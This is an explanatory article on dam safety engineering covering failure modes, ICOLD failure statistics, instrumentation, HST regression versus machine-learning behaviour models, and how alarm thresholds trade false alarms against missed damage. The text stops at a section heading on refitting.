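# Checking AI predictions in dam safety and hydropower engineering

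## How engineers judge whether a dam is safe

Dam safety engineers work to keep a dam from releasing its reservoir onto the people below. They do this largely by inspecting the structure and reading instruments that measure its movement, the amount of water seeping through it, and the water pressure inside and beneath it. Dam owners and researchers now also use machine learning, in which a computer model learns patterns from past data. *AI contribution to the monitoring and safety assessment of dams* (Nogara and Bolzon, 2026) reports that publications on the subject multiplied after 2020.

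A decision about a dam's safety often starts with a small change. A concrete dam may lean two millimetres further downstream than it did last year at the same water level, or more water may seep out below an earth dam although no rain has fallen. Someone must then decide whether to do nothing, send someone to inspect the dam, lower the reservoir or evacuate the valley. Lowering the reservoir too readily wastes water and electricity, and lowering it quickly can damage an earth dam. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses non-federal hydropower dams in the United States, lists rapid drawdown among the causes of sliding slopes in its guideline chapter *Instrumentation and Monitoring*.

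### How dams fail

A failure mode is a sequence of physical events by which a dam could release its water. Engineers list each dam's failure modes based on its geology, design, construction records and past behaviour. In *Potential Failure Mode Analysis* (2019), the Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency that owns many large dams in the western United States, calls making this list arguably the most important step of a risk analysis, because a poor list can make the rest of the analysis misleading.

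Overtopping is the simplest failure mode. Water rises over the crest and runs down the far side, where it erodes the dam itself if the dam is an embankment (a bank of compacted earth or rock). A concrete dam may withstand the flow, but the water can still erode the ground at its toe or beside it. The structure gives little warning beforehand, except where the crest has settled below its design height. Engineers therefore have to watch the river, the reservoir level and the condition of the spillway (the channel or gates through which a dam passes floods).

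Internal erosion occurs when seeping water carries soil particles away until it has opened a path through the dam or its foundation. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Internal Erosion Risks for Embankments and Foundations* breaks the process into steps. The reservoir is high enough to drive the flow, and erosion starts. The water exits where no adequate filter (a layer of graded sand or gravel) holds the particles back. The soil above the growing tunnel forms a roof instead of collapsing into it. Nothing upstream limits the flow or plugs the hole. People then fail to detect the leak or to stop it, and the dam breaches. As this happens, seepage may increase or turn cloudy, the surface may sink, and water pressure in the soil may fluctuate. Still, FERC's draft chapter *Internal Erosion and Piping* (2020) describes internal erosion as one of the most difficult failure mechanisms to understand and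 predict.

Embankment slopes can also slide when they are too steep or when water pressure inside them weakens the soil. Bulges, cracks and a settling crest can all precede a slide. An earthquake may cause a slide without these warning signs, because shaking can liquefy loose, saturated soil so that it suddenly loses its strength.

A concrete gravity dam resists the reservoir by its weight and by friction on its base, while an arch dam passes much of the load into the rock on either side. Water that gets beneath a gravity dam pushes upward, which engineers call uplift, and reduces that friction. Drainage holes relieve the pressure and, according to *Risk Analysis for Concrete Gravity Structures* (2019), significantly increase resistance to sliding. *Risk Analysis for Concrete Arch Dams* notes, however, that drains plug up if nobody maintains them. Sliding may occur along a badly cleaned joint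 between two layers of concrete. It may also occur in the rock, where a wedge between intersecting cracks can shift and rupture the dam above it. Signs of such trouble include rising uplift and movement that does not reverse when the water level and temperature return to their earlier values.

### How often dams fail, and in what conditions

The most complete count of large dam failures comes from the International Commission on Large Dams (ICOLD), the profession's international body. The printed edition, ICOLD (2026) by its copyright date, came out in December 2025, according to the publisher's page for the *ICOLD Bulletins Series*, but its list of failures ends in May 2018. The following figures come from the committee's final draft, ICOLD (2019), whose list ends in the same month.

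The draft lists 322 failures, nearly all of dams at least 15 metres high or with reservoirs above three million cubic metres. A failure means an uncontrolled release of water or a total loss of the structure's integrity. The list leaves out dams made of mine waste, as well as accidents confined to spillways or gates. Reporting is uneven, with Asian countries reporting failures for 0.19% of their dams, against roughly 0.8% to 1.5% on most other continents. The committee therefore dropped some Asian data and worked with 311 failures among 35,230 dams, or about 0.9%. Forty failures happened between 2000 and 2018, a little over two a year. The Association of State Dam Safety Officials counted 296 failures in the United States alone from 2005 to 2019 (ASDSO, 2020). Its count is higher presumably because most of those dams were too small for ICOLD's list.

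ICOLD sorted the failures by mode and by what was happening at the time:

| Failure mode | Normal operation | Flood | Earthquake | Other or unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embankment: overtopping | 3 | 88 | 0 | 18 | 109 |
| Embankment: internal erosion | 57 | 12 | 0 | 17 | 86 |
| Embankment: structural failure | 24 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 48 |
| Embankment: unknown mode | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Concrete or masonry: overtopping | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
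| Concrete or masonry: internal erosion in the foundation | 11 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 15 |
| Concrete or masonry: foundation failure | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Concrete or masonry: structural failure | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Concrete or masonry: unknown mode | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

For embankment dams, this works out to 44% overtopping, 35% internal erosion and 19% structural failure. (The draft's conclusion gives 40%, 39% and 21%, which its table does not support.) Floods cause almost all overtopping. Internal erosion mostly happens on ordinary days, which is why FERC's *Internal Erosion* (2010) suggests that it may pose a higher risk than rare floods and earthquakes. A good river forecast would therefore do little to prevent internal erosion, and the same is true of a good seepage record and overtopping.

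Of the flood failures for which ICOLD knew the size of the flood, 59 happened in floods smaller than the dam was supposed to withstand and 33 in larger ones. One reason is that moderate floods are more common than extreme ones. ICOLD also points to old design floods that engineers had set too low, and to spillways that malfunctioned.

Behaviour that matches a dam's past is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, which matters for any method that learns from that past. About half of all failures happen within the first five years of a dam's life, when its instrument record is shortest. This problem may be growing in some places. Down To Earth's *Newly built dams in low income countries failing increasingly* reports on a study that found rising failure rates among new dams in low-income regions and expects 23 large dams to fail worldwide between 2023 and 2035. Past readings can also miss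 design faults. ICOLD traced 162 failures to inadequate design and only 10 to poor maintenance or surveillance, though it gives no such cause for 105. A dam with too small a spillway can produce regular readings for decades, until a flood exceeds the spillway's capacity.

### What engineers measure, and what they look for

Displacement is the main measurement on concrete dams. Engineers measure it with a pendulum, a long wire hanging in a shaft inside the dam. Changes in the distance between the wire and the shaft wall at each level show how far the dam has tilted or bent. Surveyors also measure the positions of fixed marks on the surface. Much of the movement is harmless. The dam leans as the reservoir rises, and it flexes with the seasons as the concrete warms and cools. Engineers therefore embed thermometers, which matter most in arch dams. They also fit gauges across joints and cracks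 to record how far these open.

Piezometers measure water pressure, which engineers call pore pressure within soil or concrete and uplift under the base of a concrete dam. On an embankment dam, a steady rise may mean that a slope is losing stability, and FERC's *Threshold Values and Action Levels* (2020) tells engineers to look for episodic jumps as a sign of internal erosion. An open standpipe piezometer, essentially a tube in which the water level shows the pressure, is cheap and reliable but responds slowly in tight clay. A vibrating-wire piezometer responds almost immediately and suits automatic recording, but its zero point can drift, which looks like a change in the dam.

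Engineers usually measure seepage with a weir, a notched plate where the depth of the water gives the rate of flow. A drop in seepage can be as worrying as a rise, since a drain that runs dry may mean that the water has found another way out. Design calculations rarely give a useful limit for weir readings, so engineers compare each reading with past ones and look at how fast the flow is changing.

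Instruments take readings only where they are installed. A person walking the dam can notice a wet patch, a depression, a crack or a line of posts that is no longer straight, and can see how these features relate to one another. These observations are mostly qualitative, and FERC treats them as the natural complement to instrument data. The US Army Corps of Engineers states in its manual *Engineering and Design Instrumentation Embankment Dams and Levees* that instruments cannot substitute for skilled, diligent and responsible people.

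### From a reading to a decision

Technicians take the readings, or a logger records them automatically. An engineer, or software set up by an engineer, then compares each reading with an expected value. The expected value may simply be the range of past readings, but it is better to use a behaviour model, which predicts what an instrument on a sound dam should read at a given water level, temperature and age. For concrete dams, the standard statistical model has long been the hydrostatic-seasonal-time (HST) regression. The measured value minus the predicted value is called the residual. If a residual or a raw reading passes a set limit, called the warning threshold, somebody must investigate.

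FERC lists possible responses to an unusual reading: verify it, have an engineer evaluate it, monitor more often, open a formal investigation, or reduce the risk. It asks owners to set a deadline and a notification procedure for each action. Verification comes early because an odd survey result may reflect poor surveying rather than a change in the dam. If the reading is confirmed, an engineer asks which failure mode could explain it and what else should then have changed. Extra downstream movement is more concerning when uplift has also risen than when it follows an unusually cold month.

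Who does each job varies by country and owner, but usually the owner's staff take the measurements, a dam engineer interprets them, and outside specialists join for a formal investigation. The owner decides whether to restrict or lower the reservoir. Public authorities generally order evacuations, acting on the owner's warning. Regulators review the monitoring system itself. Under the US rule quoted in a training presentation by FERC (2020), a licensee must install and maintain suitable instruments wherever it has found or anticipates a condition that might affect stability, and FERC's Regional Engineer must find them satisfactory.

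### What machine learning adds to the chain

A machine-learning model is a formula with many adjustable numbers. In training, a computer tunes them until the formula's outputs come close to known answers. Suppose an owner has ten years of pendulum readings, with the water level and air temperature for each day. The computer might fit the model to the first eight years, called the training data. The fitting works out from the record how strongly the dam responds to a cold week, so nobody needs to specify it.

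A model that closely fits those eight years may still predict badly, because a flexible enough model can reproduce its training data, including the measurement errors. The analyst therefore holds back the last two years of data and compares the model's predictions for that period with the pendulum readings. One common score is the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the prediction errors in millimetres. Many analysts also set aside a separate "validation set" for choosing between versions of the model. In engineering, validation has a broader meaning. It is a check of whether the output is accurate enough for its intended use, based on evidence that played no part in building the model. Testing on two years of ordinary weather cannot establish whether the model is accurate enough to use in an extreme flood.

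A finite element model uses the equations of mechanics to calculate how a dam moves and where stress develops. The engineer divides the dam and its foundation into small elements, assigns each one a stiffness, weight and strength, and applies the water pressure and temperature. A computer then solves the equations. Because the method does not depend on past readings, an engineer can use it to study a water level the reservoir has never reached or a crack that has not formed. Engineers still adjust the material properties to match measurements, and their modelling choices affect the results. The editorial *Advances in Dam Engineering of the 21st Century* (2025) describes a comparison of earthquake analyses for two concrete gravity dams, Koyna and Pine Flat, in which defensible choices across three software packages led to noticeably different responses.

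A dam in service has no record of its own failure, so most machine learning models learn healthy behaviour. Researchers who want examples of damage often simulate them with finite element models. Nogara and Bolzon therefore describe machine learning in this field as typically a preliminary step before diagnosis. A large residual shows that the dam, the instrument or the model has departed from the expected pattern. Engineers still have to work out which of the three it was and whether anyone is in danger.

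Four uses of machine learning are relevant to dam safety. In behaviour prediction, a model supplies the expected instrument reading, and an error in it can hide damage or raise a false alarm. In image inspection, software searches photographs, often taken by drones, for cracks and other surface damage that an inspector might miss or be unable to reach. Inflow forecasting estimates how much water the river will bring over the coming hours or days, which operators need to know before they open gates. Of the four uses, it bears most directly on overtopping. In equipment monitoring, a model looks for early signs of faults in turbines, gates and their machinery. A turbine fault may only reduce electricity generation, but a gate that will not open in a flood can cause the dam to fail. ICOLD attributes ten failures to hydromechanical equipment and another thirteen to spillway capacity that was included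 in the design but unavailable when needed.

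## Models that predict how a sound dam should behave

The hydrostatic-seasonal-time (HST) model, the usual behaviour model for concrete dams, adds together the effects of the water level, the season and the dam's age. Salazar, Morán and colleagues, in *Data-based models for the prediction of dam behaviour*, credit Willm and Beaujoint with proposing it in 1967. Nogara and Bolzon cite Ferry and Willm's 1958 conference paper on pendulum readings. Water Power Magazine's *An analytical approach to monitoring* attributes the method to the French power company Électricité de France (EDF). Many machine-learning behaviour models use much the same inputs to predict the same readings.

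### The HST formula

An HST model predicts one instrument at a time. For the displacement of a given point on the dam, the formula is

$$\hat{y} = F_1(h) + F_2(s) + F_3(t)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the expected displacement, $h$ the reservoir level, $s$ the time of year and $t$ the time since a chosen starting date. The water term is a fourth-degree polynomial:

$$F_1(h) = a_0 + a_1h + a_2h^2 + a_3h^3 + a_4h^4$$

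Water pressure increases with depth, so the total force on the dam grows with the square of the water's height, and the turning effect about the base grows with the cube. The last metre of water to fill the reservoir therefore moves the dam much more than the first. A fourth-degree polynomial can fit this curved relationship, which a straight line cannot. The movement is reversible, since the dam springs back when the water falls.

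The seasonal term repeats every year:

$$F_2(s) = a_5\cos s + a_6\sin s + a_7\sin^2 s + a_8\sin s\cos s, \qquad s = \frac{2\pi d}{365.25}$$

Here $d$ is the number of days since 1 January. The sine and cosine form a yearly wave, and the fitting sets its height and the date of its peak. The date has to be adjustable because thick concrete warms and cools slowly. Guzmán Sejas, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Developing Statistical and Multilayer Perceptron Neural Network Models for a Concrete Dam*, describe the effect as a weakened copy of the air temperature, with a delay that depends on the depth along the section. The last two terms add a half-yearly wave so the curve can rise faster than it falls. This seasonal movement is also reversible.

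The time term covers changes that do not reverse. In its original form it was

$$F_3(t) = a_9\log t + a_{10}e^{t}$$

Concrete creeps, meaning that it keeps deforming slowly under a steady load, and in some dams it also swells or deteriorates. Models represent these slow changes with a time term, and engineers have tried many versions of it. Juan Mata, of Portugal's National Laboratory for Civil Engineering, used $a_9t + a_{10}e^{-t}$, in which the exponential part dies away. Carrère added a step to allow for a sudden change in the dam's response. In any version, the time term can also fit slow damage that was already under way during the fitting period, which makes that damage part of the "expected" value. An engineer should therefore check the size and direction of the time term as well as the residual.

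The method of least squares fits the coefficients $a_0$ to $a_{10}$ to the dam's past readings by minimising the sum of the squared differences between those readings and the formula's results. Each coefficient multiplies a known quantity, so HST is a form of multiple linear regression even though its curves are not straight lines.

In this illustrative example, displacement is measured from a reference reading, and downstream movement is positive. On a late-summer day the reservoir is high, and the water term is +12 mm. The warm concrete has expanded and bent the dam upstream, so the seasonal term is −4 mm. The time term adds +1 mm. The expected displacement is 12 − 4 + 1 = 9 mm. The pendulum reads 11 mm, so the residual is 2 mm. Whether 2 mm exceeds the warning threshold depends on how much this instrument's readings normally differ from the predictions.

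### What the formula leaves out

HST treats its three effects as independent, but on many dams they are not. If an operator fills the reservoir every spring and draws it down every autumn, high water and warm weather arrive together each year, and a least-squares fit may attribute movement caused by warmth to the water. The total prediction can still be accurate while the operator keeps to that schedule, but the separate terms will mislead anyone who interprets them, and the prediction may fail in a year when the schedule changes. The water also affects the dam's temperature directly, because it covers part of the upstream face.

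HST also predicts less accurately in unusually warm or cold years, because its seasonal term depends on the calendar and not on the weather. Penot and colleagues introduced a version called HSTT, which corrects the seasonal term with the measured air temperature. Salazar and colleagues report that EDF obtained more accurate predictions with HSTT than with HST, especially during the European heat wave of 2003. The hydrostatic-temperature-time (HTT) model replaces the seasonal term with readings from thermometers inside the dam. Its users have to choose which thermometers to include, and many dams may not have suitable ones.

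Dams also respond to some loads with a delay. Guedes and Coelho modelled leakage at Itaipú Dam using the average reservoir level from six to eleven days before each measurement. At El Atazar Dam, Sánchez Caro added 30-day and 60-day averages of the water level to HST. Choosing these periods for accuracy alone can produce a physically odd model. Demirkaya and Balcilar got their best predictions from the previous 30 days of data for every input, but this would mean the dam responds with the same delay to the water, the air and its own internal temperature.

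Leakage and uplift are harder to predict than displacement, and Salazar and colleagues consider HST and other linear regressions unsuitable for predicting them. A more flexible method can help most with these two quantities.

### Machine-learning models

The first artificial intelligence systems for dams were expert systems, which apply knowledge written down by specialists rather than learning from data. Engineers at the Italian company ISMES were building them around 1990. *The role of AI technology in the management of dam safety* (Comerford, Salvaneschi and colleagues, 1992) describes one called DAMSAFE, which contained a network of eighty processes that can occur in a dam and the conditions under which one leads to another. The developers compiled the network from published failures and discussions with experts. The program picked out features such as trends and peaks in the instrument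 data and matched them to processes that might explain them. Its developers wrote that it assisted engineers rather than providing answers. *Improved monitoring and surveillance through integration of artificial intelligence and information* (Lazzari and Salvaneschi, 1994) reports that components of the wider project, which also included a system called MISTRAL, had been operational since 1992.

Machine learning instead fits relationships to the record. According to Guzmán Sejas and colleagues, it began gaining popularity in dam engineering in the late 1990s, mainly because HST handles nonlinear behaviour poorly.

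Neural networks were among the earliest of these models. The type most common in dam monitoring in the 2010s, the multilayer perceptron, is an extension of linear regression. Its inputs $x_j$ might be the water level, the temperature and the date. Each "hidden unit" multiplies the inputs by weights, adds them up and puts the sum through a fixed S-shaped function $g$. The prediction is a weighted sum of the results:

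$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_{l} v_l\, g\Big(\sum_{j} w_{lj}x_j + b_l\Big)$$

Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them in small steps that reduce the error. The function $g$ lets the effect of one input depend on another; without it, the formula would be an ordinary linear regression. For example, a cold week might move the dam by a different amount when the reservoir is full than when it is half empty. HST has no term for this interaction.

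A drawback of neural networks is that no single weight has a physical meaning. The analyst also has to make design choices that HST does not require, and there is little agreement on them. Simon and colleagues used three hidden units and 200,000 training iterations, while Tayfur and colleagues used five units and 10,000 iterations. Mata tried networks of 3 to 30 units and trained each one five times from different starting weights. Neural networks are flexible, so they can easily fit the noise in their training data. In one set of results by Ranković and colleagues, the correlation between predictions and measurements was similar on old and new data, but the errors were up to seven times larger on the new data. Correlation only measures whether two series rise and fall together, so it can be high even when every prediction is wrong by several millimetres.

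Support vector regression fits curved relationships by transforming the inputs into a larger set of variables in which a straight-line fit works. It ignores errors below a chosen tolerance, which keeps the fit from following every small measurement error. The method can generalise well, but like neural networks it is sensitive to its settings, and the transformed variables are hard for an engineer to interpret.

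A decision tree sorts past readings into groups using simple tests, such as whether the water stood above 80 metres and whether the previous month was warm. It then predicts the average of the readings in the group that matches the new conditions. A random forest averages many trees, each built from a different random sample of the data. Boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Nogara and Bolzon find that these tree-based methods need little data preparation, tolerate irrelevant inputs and depend less on tuning. Nobody can follow hundreds of trees by eye, but an analyst can calculate how much each input contributes and plot how the prediction changes as that input changes.

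All these models normally treat each reading separately, so the analyst must supply any history as an extra input. A recurrent network processes the record in time order and carries a set of stored numbers from one step to the next. In a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, small trainable functions called gates control how much of the stored information to keep, replace or pass on. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) works similarly but has fewer adjustable numbers, or weights. These networks suit delayed effects because training can find the delay, but the delay is then harder to inspect. An engineer can see and question a 30-day average temperature supplied as an input, whereas a recurrent network spreads the same effect across many weights.

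Salazar and colleagues think that engineers make too much of the contrast between a transparent HST and a "black box" network. If a network predicts an instrument's readings far better than HST does, HST's assumptions probably do not hold there, and its division into water, season and time may be wrong. This is a fair objection to trusting HST's terms merely because they are readable. They suggest studying the network instead, by changing one input while holding the others fixed (a simple sensitivity analysis), as Mata did to find how an arch dam responded to the water level in each season. However, the network needs a separate analysis each time someone asks why it predicted 9 mm, while HST provides its terms with every prediction.

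Some models also take the instrument's own previous reading as an input. This can greatly improve accuracy but also hide the damage the model is meant to reveal. Suppose a damaged dam moves an extra 0.1 mm every week. After a year it is about 5 mm out of place. A model that starts from last week's reading may never be wrong by much more than 0.1 mm, and if the analyst keeps refitting it to new data, even that error can disappear. Riquelme and colleagues improved a neural network's accuracy by several orders of magnitude with this approach, but Salazar and colleagues warn that such a model would treat a gradual anomaly as ordinary behaviour. The analyst can avoid this by fitting the model once and then giving it its own earlier predictions instead of measurements, although errors may build up.

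### Published accuracy

The table gives error figures from several comparisons on concrete dams, as Nogara and Bolzon report them. Babadi, Mirzabozorg and Baharan (2025), in *Predictive modeling of concrete arch dam behavior*, compared tree-based models with a type of neural network. Mata, Salazar and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of Machine Learning Models for Structural Dam Behaviour Interpretation and Prediction*, compared three common families of models. Alocén and colleagues used pendulum records from three dams and included HST. Huang and colleagues tested recurrent networks, and Cao and colleagues varied the inputs to one recurrent design.

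| Study | What was compared | Displacement error |
|---|---|---|
| Babadi and colleagues | Tree-based models; neural network | 3 mm; 3.8 mm (MAE) |
| Mata and colleagues | Support vector regression, neural network, random forest | 1.8 to 2 mm (MAE) |
| Alocén and colleagues | HST and several machine-learning models | 0.5 to 2 mm (RMSE) |
| Huang and colleagues | LSTM; more elaborate recurrent networks | 0.80 to 0.92 mm; 0.55 to 0.57 mm (RMSE) |
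| Cao and colleagues | Full inputs; some inputs removed; past displacements only | 0.30 mm; 0.77 to 0.95 mm; up to 1.39 mm (MAE) |

MAE is the mean absolute error. RMSE, the root mean square error, gives extra weight to large errors and is never smaller than the MAE for the same predictions. The rows are not a ranking, because the dams move by different amounts and the researchers tested the models over different periods. An error of 2 mm is small for a dam that moves 80 mm a year, but it makes the predictions useless for one that moves 3 mm.

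Comparisons within a row are more informative. Nogara and Bolzon found no consistent winner among the models that treat each reading separately. Salazar and colleagues cite a similar result from one arch dam, where newer machine-learning methods gave the most accurate predictions but no single method was best for all 14 measurements. Machine learning generally beats HST under ordinary conditions when well tuned. But Alocén and colleagues found that HST did comparatively better on two records with a strong trend over time and little data. HST's explicit time term can continue a trend that a more flexible model has too little data to learn.

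Recurrent networks usually did better than the older machine-learning methods. Hua and colleagues reported the largest improvement, for uplift pressure expressed in metres. Support vector machines and a simpler neural network had mean absolute errors of 0.83 to 0.89 m, while a GRU combined with a convolutional network, which extracts short patterns from the data, had an error of 0.15 m. For displacement, the error fell by fractions of a millimetre, which may not matter much if the instrument's reading error is similar.

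Nogara and Bolzon conclude that choices about data often affect the results more than the choice of algorithm, and the figures support this. Three algorithms in the study by Mata and colleagues came within 0.2 mm of one another, while changing the inputs to Cao's network raised its error more than fourfold. The training period also matters. At the arch dam with 14 measurements, models trained on the most recent five years sometimes outperformed models trained on records of up to 18 years. A longer record is not necessarily better if the dam no longer behaves as it did in its early years.

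Cao's most accurate version also shows why the model with the lowest error is not always the most useful. That version's inputs included displacements at related points on the same dam. If damage moved all of those points together, the model could predict much of the abnormal movement from the neighbouring instruments and leave only a small residual. Such a model may be poor at detecting that a whole block has shifted, even if it is good at detecting one faulty pendulum.

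The evidence also covers a narrow range of dams. Salazar and colleagues reviewed 59 studies from 40 papers. Of these studies, 38 predicted radial displacement (movement upstream or downstream) and 31 concerned arch dams, which make up about 5% of dams worldwide. Most of the studies did not test the model on independent data. The review is about a decade old, but Nogara and Bolzon still find that displacement gets much more attention than seepage and water pressure. Seepage and pore pressure are often the more important measurements for embankment dams, which account for about four-fifths of the failures in ICOLD's table.

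Researchers have also begun to model how dams vibrate. Guzmán Sejas and colleagues studied Baixo Sabor, a 123-metre arch dam in Portugal, using 20 accelerometers and data from 2015 to 2018. A dam's natural frequencies, the rates at which it tends to vibrate, fall when the reservoir rises and in winter as the joints open. These normal changes can be as large as those caused by damage, so engineers need a behaviour model to tell them apart. Linear regression and neural networks both predicted the frequencies well. The networks were slightly more accurate but harder to interpret.

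### Combining machine learning with physics

Nogara and Bolzon describe three ways to combine machine learning with a finite element model, so that the prediction draws on both the dam's record and the laws of mechanics.

One approach is to use a finite element model to calculate the displacement that the water and temperature should cause, then supply the result to the machine-learning model alongside other inputs such as the date. Pirker and Zenz did this in their entry to ICOLD's 2022 benchmark, a prediction exercise on a concrete arch dam. Other engineers put finite element results into an HST-type regression, so that only the size of the water term, not its shape, is fitted to the dam's record.

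Machine learning can also correct the finite element model's errors. Suppose the finite element model predicts 10 mm of movement, and the dam has usually moved 0.8 mm further than predicted in similar conditions. The machine-learning model predicts the extra 0.8 mm, so the engineer expects 10.8 mm. If the conditions are unlike anything in the record, the correction may be wrong, but most of the prediction still comes from the finite element model. A large correction is worth explaining in any conditions, because it may mean that the foundation is softer than the engineers assumed.

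The remaining approach is to generate artificial training data. Engineers run the finite element model for many combinations of water level and temperature, including some missing from the dam's record, and train a machine-learning model on the results. The machine-learning model then gives predictions faster than the finite element model can. But any error in the finite element model, such as the wrong stiffness for the rock, will affect all the simulations and carry over to the machine-learning model.

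Nogara and Bolzon find that these combinations improve predictions, particularly in conditions missing from the training data. The combinations help less with uplift and leakage in concrete dams, which Salazar and colleagues say finite element models cannot predict accurately enough.

### Why operators still use HST

HST remains common largely because it is robust and easy to interpret. It needs only the reservoir level and the date, so it works at dams with no usable temperature record. It has few coefficients, which makes it less likely to fit noise. When a residual is large, the engineer can show a colleague or a regulator how the expected value was calculated. Salazar and colleagues note that the civil engineers who make the decisions are typically unfamiliar with computer science, so a model that only its developer understands is of limited use to them.

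EDF's experience shows the trade-off between accuracy and ease of use. The French conference paper *Analyse des mesures d’auscultation des barrages avec les réseaux de neurones* (2012) reports that neural networks left significantly smaller residuals than HST, so engineers could detect anomalies sooner. It also discusses the difficulty of applying the networks, and notes that EDF used HST widely because it was robust and easy to interpret. HST was still taught ten years later, when Simon and Carvajal's *Tutorial* (2022) introduced participants at an ICOLD meeting in Marseille to SURVEY, an analysis program that offers HST and a version with rainfall added.

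Alternatives are becoming easier to obtain. CIMNE (2024), an engineering research centre in Barcelona, offers a free program called SOLDIER that lets engineers fit and interpret machine-learning behaviour models. CIMNE says the program is more precise than simple linear regression and has been tested in real-world settings, but these are the developer's own claims.

Some engineers choose a different model for each kind of measurement. In his entry to the 2022 benchmark, Simon, EDF's dam surveillance expert, used an extended HST model for displacement and neural networks only for leakage. The published evidence supports this choice. HST already predicts displacement well at many dams, and being able to explain the displacement matters more than predicting it a few tenths of a millimetre more accurately. HST fits leakage badly, so engineers lose less by replacing it there.

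## Alarm thresholds, false alarms and missed damage

Whichever model supplies the expected reading, somebody has to decide how large a residual must be before staff investigate it. If the limit is tight, staff spend time on false alarms and may stop taking warnings seriously. If it is loose, damage can grow for longer before anyone investigates.

### From a residual to an alarm

The usual threshold is a multiple of the residuals' standard deviation, which measures how widely they scatter. If the standard deviation at one pendulum is 1 mm, a limit of two standard deviations triggers an alarm whenever the reading is more than 2 mm from the prediction. If the residuals follow a normal distribution centred on zero, 4.55% of the readings from a sound dam will fall outside two standard deviations and 0.27% outside three. The method also assumes that the scatter is the same in every season and at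 every water level, and that next year's scatter will match that of past years.

A model fits its training data more closely than new data, so alarm limits based on the standard deviation of its training residuals are usually too narrow. Salazar, Toledo and colleagues (2017), in *Early detection of anomalies in dam performance*, avoided this by using only residuals from years outside the training data. They fitted a boosted-tree model to five years of data and predicted the sixth, then fitted it to six years and predicted the seventh, and so on. They gave recent years more weight and set the limits two standard deviations either side of the mean residual. Even after they set aside readings taken under unfamiliar loads, about 8% of normal readings fell outside the limits when the model used only external inputs such as water level and temperature. The readings came from a finite element model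 of La Baells, a 102-metre arch dam near Barcelona, so real damage cannot explain those outside the limits.

An analyst who doubts that the residuals follow a bell curve can use empirical quantiles, sorting the past residuals and placing the limits so that, say, 0.5% lie below the lower one and 0.5% above the upper one. Bolzon and Nogara (2026), in *Open Issues in Structural Health Monitoring and Local Failure Detection*, describe such limits as more robust to outliers and skewed distributions. The method still assumes that future residuals will resemble past ones, and it needs a long record. Ten years of weekly readings give about 520 residuals, so fewer than three lie beyond each limit, and a single misread pendulum could shift the threshold. Entrants to ICOLD's 2022 benchmark set their limits using standard deviations, quantiles and the extremes of past records.

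Quantile regression lets the width of the band change with the conditions, which is useful if a dam is harder to predict when the reservoir is full. The model predicts a limit $q$ that a chosen share $\tau$ of the readings $y$ should stay below. Training minimises a lopsided penalty:

$$L_\tau(y,q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q \end{cases}$$

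For $\tau = 0.975$, a reading 1 mm above the limit adds 0.975 to the penalty, and a reading 1 mm below it adds 0.025. The total penalty is lowest when 97.5% of the readings lie below the limit. A second limit with $\tau = 0.025$ gives the lower end of a 95% prediction interval. This method does not assume a bell curve, but it needs enough past readings under each kind of condition, and a flexible model can overfit its limits as well as its predictions.

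Conformal calibration corrects limits that are too narrow or too wide. The analyst holds back $n$ readings and records how far each lies outside the predicted band, using a negative number if it lies inside. For a 95% band, the analyst sorts these distances from smallest to largest, takes the one in position $0.95(n+1)$, rounded up, and moves both limits outwards by that amount. With 199 readings, this is the 190th distance. If it is 0.4 mm, a band from 7 to 11 mm becomes 6.6 to 11.4 mm. Nogara and Bolzon cite a study by Su and colleagues that combined this step with quantile regression in a recurrent network.

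If the held-back and new readings are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability, a new reading is guaranteed to fall inside the band at least 95% of the time, whatever the shape of the distribution. Dam readings rarely meet this condition, because they vary with the seasons and change as the dam ages. The guarantee also holds only on average across all conditions, so a band can contain 95% of all readings and still miss most of those taken on the few days when the reservoir is at its highest.

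Salazar and Mata (2025) adjust their thresholds to the density of past data and the variability of the residuals. A wider band under unfamiliar conditions prevents false alarms, but it makes the system less sensitive when the dam may be carrying its heaviest load.

### How many false alarms to expect

A dam with 100 instruments, each read once a day, produces 36,500 readings a year. If the residuals are independent and normally distributed, an alarm limit of two standard deviations will give about 1,660 false alarms a year on a sound dam (36,500 × 0.0455), or between four and five a day. A limit of three standard deviations will give about 99 a year (36,500 × 0.0027), or about two a week. The chance of at least one false alarm on a particular day is 99% with the two-standard-deviation limit and 24% with the three-standard-deviation limit.

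Real residuals are not independent, which affects when alarms occur but not the expected yearly total. If a model underestimates the effect of a heat wave, readings from many instruments may leave their bands together and stay outside for days.

Underestimating the standard deviation increases the number of false alarms. If the residuals scatter 1.5 times as widely in service as in the data used to set the limits, a limit meant to be at three standard deviations is actually at two, and 99 false alarms become 1,660. At the 8% rate from the La Baells simulation, the same 100 instruments would produce about 2,900.

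### What a wider band costs

The next table shows the number of false alarms for the same 100 instruments. It also shows the chance that a single reading falls outside the band after damage has shifted a point on the dam, assuming the residual's standard deviation is 1 mm.

| Threshold | False alarms a year | Chance of detecting a 1 mm shift | 2 mm shift | 4 mm shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 1,660 | 16% | 50% | 98% |
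| 3 mm | 99 | 2% | 16% | 84% |
| 4 mm | 2 | 0.1% | 2% | 50% |

Raising the threshold from 2 mm to 3 mm removes 94% of the false alarms, but each reading has only about a one-in-six chance of revealing a 2 mm shift. If the shift is permanent and the daily errors are independent, the average wait for an alarm rises from two days to six. With a 4 mm threshold, it is 44 days. If a technician reads the instrument once a month instead, the average waits at these three thresholds are two months, six months and more than three years. The acceptable delay depends on the failure mode. A six-day delay matters little for slow concrete swelling but could be too long for internal erosion.

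Engineers can also keep the tighter 2 mm limit and require two consecutive readings outside it before raising an alarm. If errors are independent, this would produce about 76 false alarms a year across the 100 instruments, compared with 99 from single readings at the 3 mm limit. A pair of readings would also detect a 2 mm shift one time in four, compared with one time in six for a single reading at 3 mm. The advantage shrinks when the model's errors last for several days.

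Owners can also grade their response by the size of the residual. The display that Salazar and colleagues built in 2017 shows an instrument in green when its residual is below two standard deviations, yellow between two and three, and red above three. An owner could have a technician repeat a yellow reading and an engineer evaluate a red one.

### How refitting can hide a drift

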